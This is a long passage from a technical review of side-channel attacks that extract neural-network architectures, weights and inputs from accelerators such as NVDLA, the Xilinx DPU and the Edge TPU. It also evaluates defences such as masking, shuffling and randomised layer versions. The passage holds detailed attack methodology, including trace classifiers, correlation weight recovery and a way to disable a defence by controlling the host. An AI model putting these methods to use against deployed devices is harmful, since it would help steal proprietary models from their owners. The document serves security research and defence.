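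### NVDLA on an FPGA, not in a product

Gupta and colleagues attacked NVDLA by loading the design onto an FPGA on the SASEBO-GIII, a board made for side-channel research, and measuring its power use. Only the smallest of Nvidia's three standard versions fitted, and it ran at 50 MHz. Gupta and colleagues call their target a commercial accelerator. The design is commercial, since Nvidia builds it into several of its Jetson Xavier computers, but they did not measure one of those computers.

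The FPGA also contained a simple processor running Linux, whose background tasks added noise to the traces. This made the test more realistic, but the processor was much smaller than the accelerator. In a Jetson Xavier, the accelerator shares a chip with a GPU and several CPU cores, which could hide its signal much better.

A network of only four layers took about half a second per inference, too long for the oscilloscope to record in full detail, so the researchers ran the same inference repeatedly and recorded a later part each time. This method requires a device that the attacker can run many times, unlike TPUXtract, which needed only one inference from the victim's Edge TPU.

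### How a convolution's settings affect the trace

NVDLA uses the same multipliers for convolutions and fully connected layers, but a convolution produces evenly spaced peaks in a trace, while a fully connected layer produces a continuous series of fine ones. Gupta and colleagues could therefore tell the two layer types apart by eye, which Treff could not do on the NCS2. Pooling has its own circuit and produces a much weaker signal.

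Kernel size affects how long a convolution takes. In the 3×3 example in the 2023 preprint by Gupta and colleagues, the chip processes each kernel row in two passes. It first applies two weights together to a group of neighbouring positions, then applies the third weight alone, so the three rows take six passes. If the chip handles larger kernels the same way, a 5×5 kernel takes 15 passes and a 7×7 kernel takes 28, which makes the three sizes easy to distinguish by time.

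The number of filters affects both the duration and the strength of the signal. The small NVDLA processes up to eight filters at once, so a layer with 20 filters runs in batches of eight, eight and four. An attacker who sees three batches knows the layer has between 17 and 24 filters. The signal is stronger when more filters run together, so the strength of the last batch reveals that it contains four. A fully connected layer with 500 neurons appears as 62 long peaks, each for eight neurons, followed by a smaller peak for the remaining four.

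Pooling was harder to analyse. The circuit processes one block of pixels per clock cycle whether it averages them or keeps the largest value, so both types of pooling take equally long. Gupta and colleagues could not distinguish them by eye.

### Eight classifiers and one test network

To automate the attack, the researchers trained about 42 variants of a four-layer network that recognises handwritten digits. They used traces from some of these to train eight classifiers, each predicting one setting or a pair of settings. The attacker does this training before the attack, whereas TPUXtract builds its templates during it.

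The researchers then tested the classifiers on new traces from their own networks and on 100 traces of LeNet's first convolution and pooling layer.

| Setting | Possible answers | Accuracy on own networks | Accuracy on LeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel size | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Padding | 5 | 100% | 99% |
| Stride | 5 | 99.6% | 98% |
| Filters in a batch | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Kernel size and filters together | 12 | 99.9% | 97% |
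| Pooling type | 2 | 96.7% | 95% |
| Pooling size | 2 | 99.0% | 99% |
| Pooling stride | 2 | 100% | 99% |

The LeNet results come from repeated recordings of the same two layers, so an accuracy of 99% means that the classifier misread one recording in 100, not one layer in 100. An attacker who took a majority vote over the recordings would have got every setting right, but the evidence covers only two layers.

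The convolution, too, may have been in the classifiers' training data. The LeNet supplied with Caffe, the software Gupta and colleagues used for training, begins with 20 filters of size 5×5, a stride of 1 and no padding. One of the 42 training networks has the same convolution, and all five convolution classifiers were trained on that network. If the researchers used Caffe's LeNet, they tested whether the classifiers could recognise a layer from their training data in a different network.

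Gupta and colleagues argue that the attack should also work on larger networks, because they use the same kinds of layer. But their training networks always placed the convolution first, where it received a 28×28 greyscale image. Later convolutions receive smaller inputs with many channels. Kurian and colleagues found that such differences can considerably change a layer's trace on the Edge TPU, so the classifiers might need training for each input size.

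The published summary of results also lists the number, type and order of the layers as recovered, but none of the eight classifiers predicts these, and Gupta and colleagues report no accuracy for them. In a trace of all of LeNet, they saw three large peaks from convolutions and fully connected layers. Caffe's version of the network has four such layers, so the last one, with only ten neurons, probably did not stand out. They acknowledge that counting the layers correctly may take careful inspection.

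They did not try to recover the weights, the inputs or the padding of pooling layers. They also left out activation functions, because the compiler for the small NVDLA supports only ReLU. They limited the kernel sizes to 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7, so the classifiers could not identify the 1×1 convolutions in a MobileNet or a ResNet-50.

Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier attack on NVDLA, called MERCURY, that does not require physical access. The attacker places a power sensor on the same FPGA as the accelerator, which is possible if several customers share an FPGA in a data centre. MERCURY recovered less detail about the layers, and its paper reports no results for stride or padding. The attack would not work on a finished Jetson because the owner can't add circuits to the chip.

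### What the DPU's encryption hides

The DPU normally runs on an FPGA, so an attack on it there applies to the actual product. Gongye, Luo, Xu and Fei presented such an attack at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. According to Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, the four researchers used the DPU's electromagnetic emissions to work out how it divides up its input, how many pixels and channels it processes at once, and which part of the hardware handles which channel. The attack also used information from the software that puts the design on the FPGA.

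These details matter because correlation analysis requires the attacker to predict the running totals inside the chip. Suppose a convolution covers two pixels in each of two channels, and the products are 6 and 5 in the first channel and 6 and 4 in the second. The result is always 21, but the intermediate totals depend on the design.

| Order of the calculation | Running totals |
|---|---|
| One channel after the other | 6, 11, 17, 21 |
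| One pixel after the other | 6, 12, 17, 21 |
| Both channels at once | 12, 21 |

An attacker who assumes the first order predicts a second total of 11, which has three 1s in binary. If the chip uses the second order, the total is 12, which has only two. This mismatch makes the correct weight look wrong. If the chip adds both channels at once, the attacker has to guess two weights together, a problem that also arose with 8-bit weights on the Jetson Orin Nano.

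According to a 2024 survey by Horváth and colleagues, Gongye and colleagues recovered the number and types of layers, the kernel sizes and 8-bit weights. They first identified the layers and kernel sizes from the traces, then used this information to find the weights. They predicted the signal from the number of bits that change when the chip updates a running total, as in the attack on the Jetson Nano.

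The attack on the weights requires carefully chosen inputs, which Horváth and colleagues consider a stronger assumption than knowing the inputs. The attack is easiest in the first layer, as is the method Treff and colleagues suggested for the NCS2. The survey notes that most work on weights has concentrated on the first layer, apart from attacks on binarised networks. It doesn't give the number of DPU weights recovered or the share that were correct, so its summary is evidence that weights leak from the DPU but doesn't show that anyone has copied a complete network from it.

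Knowledge of a chip's design may also help an attacker who wants to cause errors. A dissertation abstract from Northeastern University covers both side-channel attacks on the DPU and fault analysis of commercial products. It disputes the common assumption that networks using low-precision numbers are naturally resistant to flipped bits.

### Does a secret design protect the network?

AMD's encryption protects the accelerator's design but not the weights of a customer's network. An attacker who wants the weights must first work out the design, which takes time and skill, but the result can then be used against every device with the same version of the DPU. Cryptographers have long advised against relying on this kind of secrecy. A system should remain secure when everything except the key is public, because its owner can replace a stolen key much more easily than a chip.

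*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) describes an attack that requires knowledge of an accelerator's parallelism and scheduling. The paper assumes that the attacker has already reverse-engineered these details or that the accelerator follows a public design, and it cites the DPU attack as evidence that encryption does not prevent reverse engineering.

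An attacker who wants only the architecture may not need the hidden design. *Electromagnetic Side-Channel Analysis of Deep-Learning Architectures on Reconfigurable Edge Hardware*, a thesis from Georgia Tech, presents SNATCH, an attack that extracts a network's architecture from the DPU's emissions. SNATCH compares the victim's signal with recordings of known networks, so the attacker needs only a DPU they can run. TPUXtract similarly recovered layer settings from the Edge TPU, whose design Google has not published in full.

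Keeping the design secret therefore delays an attacker who wants the weights, and hinders one who wants the architecture less. The length of the delay is hard to estimate from these cases, because nobody has reported a weight attack on NVDLA with the same equipment and effort that would show how much work its public design saves. An open design also helps the defender, because a manufacturer that uses NVDLA can add protection to the circuits, while a DPU customer cannot.

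Some accelerators have a public design but settings that vary from one device to another. FINN, an open-source tool, generates an FPGA accelerator for a particular network. Lomet and colleagues used a sensor on the same FPGA to recover the degree of parallelism and numerical precision of such accelerators, distinguishing among eight configurations with over 95% accuracy.

### How accurate do stolen weights have to be?

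Horváth and colleagues used simulations to question whether an attacker who can recover a few weights could recover a whole network. Many of the attacks they reviewed were demonstrated on a single 3×3 kernel, which has nine weights, while practical networks can have millions. Errors in recovering the first layer may also grow as the attacker works through the later ones.

In the survey's example, a value in the second layer depends on 27 numbers from the first, each with an error of variance *σ*². If the errors are independent, the combined error has a variance of 27*σ*², so it is typically about five times as large as each one. This increase overstates the problem, because the correct total also varies more than the individual numbers. If those numbers are independent too, the total's variance also grows by a factor of 27, so the error stays the same size relative to the signal. New errors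 would still accumulate as the attacker recovers further layers.

The researchers then added random noise to the weights of trained networks and measured how well the networks still classified CIFAR-10 photographs. They expressed the damage as the correlation *r* between the original and altered weights. If the noise is independent of the weights and its standard deviation is *q* times theirs, then

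*r* = 1/√(1 + *q*²)

To keep 80% accuracy, MobileNet needed a correlation of 0.9995, which allows noise of only about 3% of the weights' standard deviation. DenseNet-121 needed 0.997, or noise of about 8%, even though it has more than four times as many layers. Deeper ResNets were more sensitive to noise than shallower ones. A network's sensitivity therefore depends on its design as well as its depth.

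Horváth and colleagues conclude that current attacks cannot recover MobileNet accurately enough, because those attacks reach at most 99.75%. They do not explain where this figure comes from or why it is comparable to a correlation. The simulation also adds noise to a finished network and does not reproduce an attack in which early mistakes lead to later ones. Errors in 8-bit weights may have a different effect from evenly spread noise. GoogleNet tolerated many wrong weights in the simulated attack by Jap and colleagues. The survey gives good reason to doubt that nine correct weights prove an attack would work on a whole network, but it does not show that a complete copy is impossible.

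### Unusual kernels and recognisable digits

The survey also includes measurements on a ZCU104 board with a commercial Xilinx accelerator, probably the DPU. Its comparison of 1×4 and 2×2 kernels, described in the first section, tested the assumption of square kernels that all the architecture attacks it reviews make. Many of these attacks also consider only strides of 1 and 2 and four activation functions. Their success rates apply to networks that fit these assumptions. An attacker who mistakes a 1×4 kernel for a 2×2 one will probably also fail to recover the weights. The traces for the two kernels differed slightly, which suggests that including unusual kernels in the search would often prevent this mistake.

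In another experiment, Horváth and colleagues recorded emissions while the accelerator classified handwritten digits from MNIST, then trained a classifier to identify the input digit from the trace. The classifier was right for 886 of 1,000 test traces, although the researchers could see no difference between the traces by eye. It recognised 92 of 93 zeros but only 60 of 76 nines.

The attack revealed less than Power2Picture did because the classifier did not reconstruct any images. But it required no knowledge of the network's architecture or weights, which earlier attacks on inputs had usually assumed. The traces covered the whole inference, so the classifier may have learned from the network's output as well as from the image. The attacker still needs a device running the same network to collect labelled traces.

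## Defences that can be added to existing chips

Most defences against power and electromagnetic attacks come from cryptography and require changes to the chip. Someone who has bought an Edge TPU can change only the network and the software that runs it. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian et al.) proposes a defence that works within these limits by training several interchangeable versions of each layer and choosing among them at random for every inference. This reduced leakage on the Edge TPU, but the leakage remained easy to detect in two image classifiers.

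### Why cryptographic defences need a different chip

Masking splits each value into random shares. To multiply an input of 9 by a weight of 3, for example, the chip draws a random number, such as 200, as one share. The other share is 9 − 200, which is 65 in arithmetic that wraps around at 256. The chip multiplies both shares by 3, which gives 88 and 195, and adds the results to get 27, the correct product. The random number changes every time, so neither share alone reveals the input, and an attacker can't predict the signal that each guess of the weight would cause.

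Multiplication and addition can be done on each share separately, but a ReLU depends on the sign of the total, which neither share reveals, so it needs new circuits. *MaskedNet* (2019) describes a design with such circuits for a binarised network on an FPGA. According to *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021), an attack that needed 200 traces on the unprotected design still failed after 100,000 on the masked one. MaskedNet left part of the calculation unmasked, and *BoMaNet* (2020) extended masking to the entire network.

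In *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021) tested the fully masked design with two million traces, which took a week to record. They detected leakage only near the start, when the chip loads the image. The design took only 3% longer to run than the unprotected one, but it needed 5.4 times as much of the FPGA's logic, or 4.7 times with a faster adder. Another masked accelerator, described in *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks*, had an energy overhead of 5.5 times.

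Shuffling performs the same operations in a random order. If a multiplication can happen at any of *N* moments, it happens at the moment the attacker examines in only about one trace in *N*. This lowers the correlation by a factor of *N*, so the attacker needs about *N*² times as many traces. For a layer of 1,024 neurons, Dubey and colleagues estimated an increase of about a million times. They randomised only the neuron at which the chip starts, which required hardly any extra circuitry.

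Experiments on shuffling have used far fewer traces than this theory predicts an attack would need. *BlackJack* (2023) builds shuffling into the hardware. An attack on its unprotected network needed 100 traces. With shuffling, 200 traces gave a copy with 11.7% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for the original, and 1,000 traces made no difference. But according to the theory, shuffling among just ten positions should already raise the number needed to 10,000. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) shuffles in software and reports that an attack still failed with 50,000 traces, ten times as many as it used on the unprotected network.

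Balanced logic pairs each wire with another that carries the opposite value, so the chip draws the same current whatever the data. The two wires must match very closely. Dubey and colleagues cite a well-balanced circuit that still leaked information to a probe placed close to the chip.

The owner of an Edge TPU can't use any of these methods. The circuits are fixed, and the compiler accepts only certain network operations, not the low-level instructions that masking needs. Shuffling works on chips that process neurons one after another, but the Edge TPU performs thousands of multiplications at once. Random delays and dummy operations obscure when a calculation happens, and enclaves and memory clearing protect the network before it reaches the chip. None of these defences changes the numbers the chip processes.

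### Training interchangeable versions

*No TPU Left Behind* trains *V* versions of each layer, each with its own weights. At every training step, the program picks one version of each layer at random, runs a batch of images through that combination, and adjusts only the versions it picked. Each version learns to work with every version of the neighbouring layers. A network with *L* layers has *V*<sup>*L*</sup> possible combinations, so six layers with two versions each give 64.

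The versions could still end up nearly alike, so the researchers add a term for their cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and −1 for weights that point in opposite directions. They print the quantity that training minimises as

*L*<sub>total</sub> = *L*<sub>task</sub> − *λ* · *L*<sub>div</sub>

Here *L*<sub>task</sub> is the network's error on the images, *L*<sub>div</sub> is the total similarity between versions, and *λ* sets how much the similarity counts. The minus sign gives similar versions a lower score, so training would favour them, which is the opposite of what the researchers want. If *L*<sub>task</sub> is 0.5 and *λ* is 0.3, two identical versions score 0.2 and two unrelated ones score 0.5.

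The main text repeats the error, explaining that the method subtracts similarity to increase dissimilarity. The appendix describes the term as penalising similarity, which requires a plus sign. The software probably uses the correct sign, because the wrong one would have produced nearly identical versions, and choosing randomly between them would hardly have reduced the leakage.

### Choosing a version without conditional instructions

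The Edge TPU has no instruction for "if *r* is 2, use version 2". The defence instead has the chip multiply each version by its entry in a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1, and add the results. If three versions of a weight are 12, −7 and 30 and the vector is (0, 1, 0), the chip calculates 12·0 + (−7)·1 + 30·0 = −7.

This doesn't work for convolutions, because the compiler requires their weights to be constant. The chip instead performs the convolution with all *V* versions in random order, multiplies each result by its entry in the vector, which makes all but one of them zero, and adds them together. With three versions, a convolution of 37.7 million multiplications would need about 113 million.

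The network's file must also contain every version of each protected layer. The researchers report that model size and running time grow linearly with *V*, and they call the overhead moderate. A developer can limit this overhead by protecting only some layers.

The one-hot vectors reach the chip as extra inputs, one for each protected layer. An attacker who controls the host could send the same vectors every time to switch off the random choice. A control experiment in the first version of the paper fixed the random values this way. The defence is useful only if the attacker can't reprogram the host or predict its random numbers.

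### How many more traces the attacker needs

Suppose that the prediction for a correct weight has a correlation of *r*<sub>0</sub> with the signal of an unprotected chip. With *V* versions, the chip uses the version the attacker is trying to recover in only one inference out of *V*. If the other versions cause unrelated signals, the covariance between prediction and signal falls to 1/*V* of its former value, while the variances stay about the same. The correlation is then

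*r* = *r*<sub>0</sub>/*V*

The number of traces needed grows with 1/*r*², so with *V* versions the attacker needs *V*² times as many. The average 8-bit weight on the Jetson Orin Nano took about 300,000 traces to recover. Four versions would raise that to 4.8 million and make the model about four times as large and as slow to run. This matches the paper's claim that security grows quadratically while overhead grows linearly.

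The argument is weaker for convolutions, because the chip calculates every version in every inference and changes only the order. An attacker can add together the *V* parts of the trace in which the versions run. The sum always contains the signal the attacker wants, plus the signals from *V* − 1 other versions. Its variance is *V* times as large, so the correlation is

*r* = *r*<sub>0</sub>/√*V*

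The attacker now needs only *V* times as many traces, or 1.2 million in the example. Recovering one version of each layer is enough for a working copy, because training has made the versions interchangeable.

Deeper layers may be better protected. To attack the third layer, the attacker has to calculate its inputs, which depend on which versions of the first two layers the chip used. With two versions per layer, a guess at those two choices is right in one inference out of four, and a guess that also covers the third layer is right in one out of eight. If the combinations produce unrelated values, the attacker needs 64 times as many traces. The increase will be smaller if different versions of a layer have similar outputs, which is likely to some extent because the next layer has to work with all of them.

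### What the leakage test measures

The researchers evaluate their defence with a statistical test for leakage and do not try to recover weights. They use Welch's *t*-test, as Horvath and colleagues did on the Jetson Nano, but vary the image instead of a weight. The test compares traces from inferences on a single fixed image with traces from inferences on random images. A score above 4.5 or below −4.5 again counts as evidence of leakage, which here means that the signal depends on the image. If a small difference between the two groups' averages persists, the score grows with the square root of the number of traces. A score of 3 from 20,000 traces would then become about 9.5 with 200,000, so a low score does not rule out leakage that more traces could reveal.

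Random versions increase the variances and so lower the score. *No TPU Left Behind* derives the limit

*t* ≤ *K* / √(*A* · *d*² · (*V* − 1)/*V* + *B*)

*d* is the smallest distance between the weights of any two versions, *K* is the difference between the two averages, *B* represents noise, and *A* describes how strongly the distance affects the signal. The factor (*V* − 1)/*V* is 1/2 for two versions and 7/8 for eight, and never reaches 1.

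Suppose an unprotected layer scores 100, and two versions reduce this to 50. The formula predicts that eight versions at the same distance would reduce it to 40, and an unlimited number only to about 38. Keeping two versions but doubling the distance between them would reduce it to about 28. Under this formula, then, adding versions doesn't give a quadratic improvement. The quadratic estimate is for a different quantity, how well the signal fits one version's weights.

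The formula isn't a reliable upper limit either. The proof replaces the actual effect of a difference in weights with the largest effect it could have, which can overstate the variance and make the predicted score too low. For example, the weights (3, 1) and (1, 3) are far apart, but both give an output of 4 for the input (1, 1). The proof also assumes that the versions differ only slightly, whereas strong protection requires a large difference.

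The researchers checked the formula on a small network for handwritten digits, using 100,000 traces and up to eight versions. In the first layer, predicted and measured scores differed by about 7 on average, which is too large an error for predicting whether a new configuration will fall below 4.5. In the much smaller second layer, adding versions brought the versions closer together, which cancels some of the benefit.

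### Scores on the Edge TPU

The table gives the highest *t*-score for each layer of two image classifiers, from 20,000 traces per network. Every layer with weights in the CIFAR-10 network has two versions, while in EfficientNet-EdgeTPU-S only the first two convolutions are protected, with three versions each. The last column is the squared ratio of the two scores, which is roughly the factor by which the number of traces must grow for the test to reach the same score.

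| Network and layer | Unprotected | Protected | Increase in traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolution 1 | 207 | 186 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, convolution 2 | 542 | 280 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, convolution 3 | 461 | 184 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-10, convolution 4 | 318 | 178 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected layers | 272 | 20 | 185 |
| EfficientNet, convolution 1 | 511 | 146 | 12 |
| EfficientNet, convolution 2 | 285 | 146 | 3.8 |
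| EfficientNet, convolution 3 (single version) | 316 | 73 | 19 |
| EfficientNet, convolution 4 (single version) | 313 | 73 | 18 |
| EfficientNet, convolution 5 (single version) | 285 | 132 | 4.7 |

Every protected score is far above the threshold of 4.5. Even the lowest, 20, would reach it with about 1,000 traces. The first convolution of the CIFAR-10 network hardly improved, probably because the chip has to load the same image whichever weights it uses. Dubey and colleagues had found the same kind of leakage in their masked design.

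The three EfficientNet layers with a single version also improved, two of them more than the protected layers. The researchers attribute this to the protected layers, whose outputs now vary even when the image doesn't. The extra operations may also have contributed. In the control experiment from the first version of the paper, these operations lowered the scores even with the random choice switched off, and switching it on roughly halved the remaining scores. The comparisons in the table have no such control, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the random choice.

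*No TPU Left Behind* reports a better result for a configuration with very different versions, in which the scores for most of a network fell below 4.5. The abstract gives a change in accuracy of less than 1%, but the first version of the paper shows some larger losses. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 91.98% to 91.52% for a one-layer network, from 97.35% to 95.89% for a two-layer network and from 97.68% to 96.30% for a three-layer network.

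### What a low score leaves open

The *t*-test is a first-order test, which means it compares only averages. Suppose a fixed image produces a signal of 10 with one version of a layer and 20 with another, while random images produce signals spread evenly between 10 and 20. Both groups average 15, so the *t*-score is close to zero, but a plot of the signals would show that the groups differ. An attacker could use this difference, for example by sorting the traces into those near 10 and those near 20.

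A second-order test compares variances, so it can detect leakage that a comparison of averages misses. Dubey and colleagues applied both tests to a building block of their masked design. With 500,000 traces, the averages showed no leakage but the variances clearly did. Exploiting such leakage is harder, and Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, knew of no attack on a neural network that had done so.

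The defence is also limited to weights. *No TPU Left Behind* assumes that the attacker already knows the layer hyperparameters, which TPUXtract can recover. An attacker could probably still recover the architecture, because the researchers located the layers in their own traces with a similar template method, and each protected convolution appears as several repetitions. The high scores for the first convolution suggest that the defence would do little to keep input images private.

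### No published weight recovery from the Edge TPU

Nobody has published an attack that recovers weights from an Edge TPU, so researchers can't yet measure how much harder the defence makes such an attack. *No TPU Left Behind* mentions earlier attacks on "TPU" accelerators, but "TPU" can mean any chip with a similar grid of multipliers. One of those attacks, by Yoshida and colleagues, targeted a 3×3 grid on an FPGA, according to Brosch and colleagues.

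In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues list weight recoveries from general-purpose processors, FPGAs and graphics processors, but they know of no attack that recovered every layer of a realistic trained network from any edge device. *Guess My Weight* (2026) reports recovering a single 32-bit weight exactly with 263 traces, but the Edge TPU uses 8-bit numbers and performs far more multiplications at once.

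The unprotected scores of 200 to 540 show that the Edge TPU's emissions depend strongly on the data it processes. This makes weight recovery plausible, but an attacker would still have to separate one multiplication from thousands of others. Brosch and colleagues studied this problem on an FPGA whose multipliers all received the same input but used different weights. They could not reliably recover any weight from the chip's total power use when eight or more multipliers ran at once, because the shared input made wrong guesses fit the measurements almost as well as right ones.

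Brosch and colleagues conclude that parallel hardware provides some protection by itself, and that masking is unnecessary above about 15 multipliers if the attacker can measure only the whole chip. This doesn't show that the Edge TPU is safe, because attacks on it use a probe close to the chip, which Brosch and colleagues exclude, and its multipliers may not all receive the same input.

Simulations by Qaiss and colleagues suggest that recovering a whole network would be difficult even without a defence. Without measurement noise, 200,000 traces were not enough to produce a working copy of ResNet-18. With realistic noise, recovering just the first layer of a smaller network required more than ten million traces. Some of the difficulty came from rounding in 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the Edge TPU would avoid because it uses 8-bit integers.
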